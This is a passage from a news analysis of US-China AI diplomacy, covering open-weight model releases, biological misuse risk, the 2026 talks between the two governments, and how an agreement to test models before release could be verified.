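Chinese experts also told Webster that because American companies are ahead, they will probably run into the worst surprises first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. That reasoning makes sense for loss of control but is much less reassuring about misuse, because the leading American models are closed and their filters stop some attackers. The first serious biological misuse could therefore involve an open-weight model whose weights would already be public.

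Amodei's programme makes agreement with China harder. He asks China to join a testing system while urging the United States to deny it chips and crack down on distillation by Chinese companies. Rivals have cooperated on narrow dangers before, and MacCarthy notes that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. But Chinese officials could easily see a test designed in America as another way to hold their industry back.

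The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in autumn 2026, but neither appears to have accepted a limit on publishing weights. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The incident channel could carry a warning that a published model had proved dangerous, which would help hospitals and DNA suppliers prepare.

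An agreement to test models for biological danger before publishing them would be easier to monitor than most arms control agreements. Each side could download the other's open-weight models on the day they appeared, retrain them and check the reported results. They would discover a breach quickly, but only after anyone could have downloaded the model.
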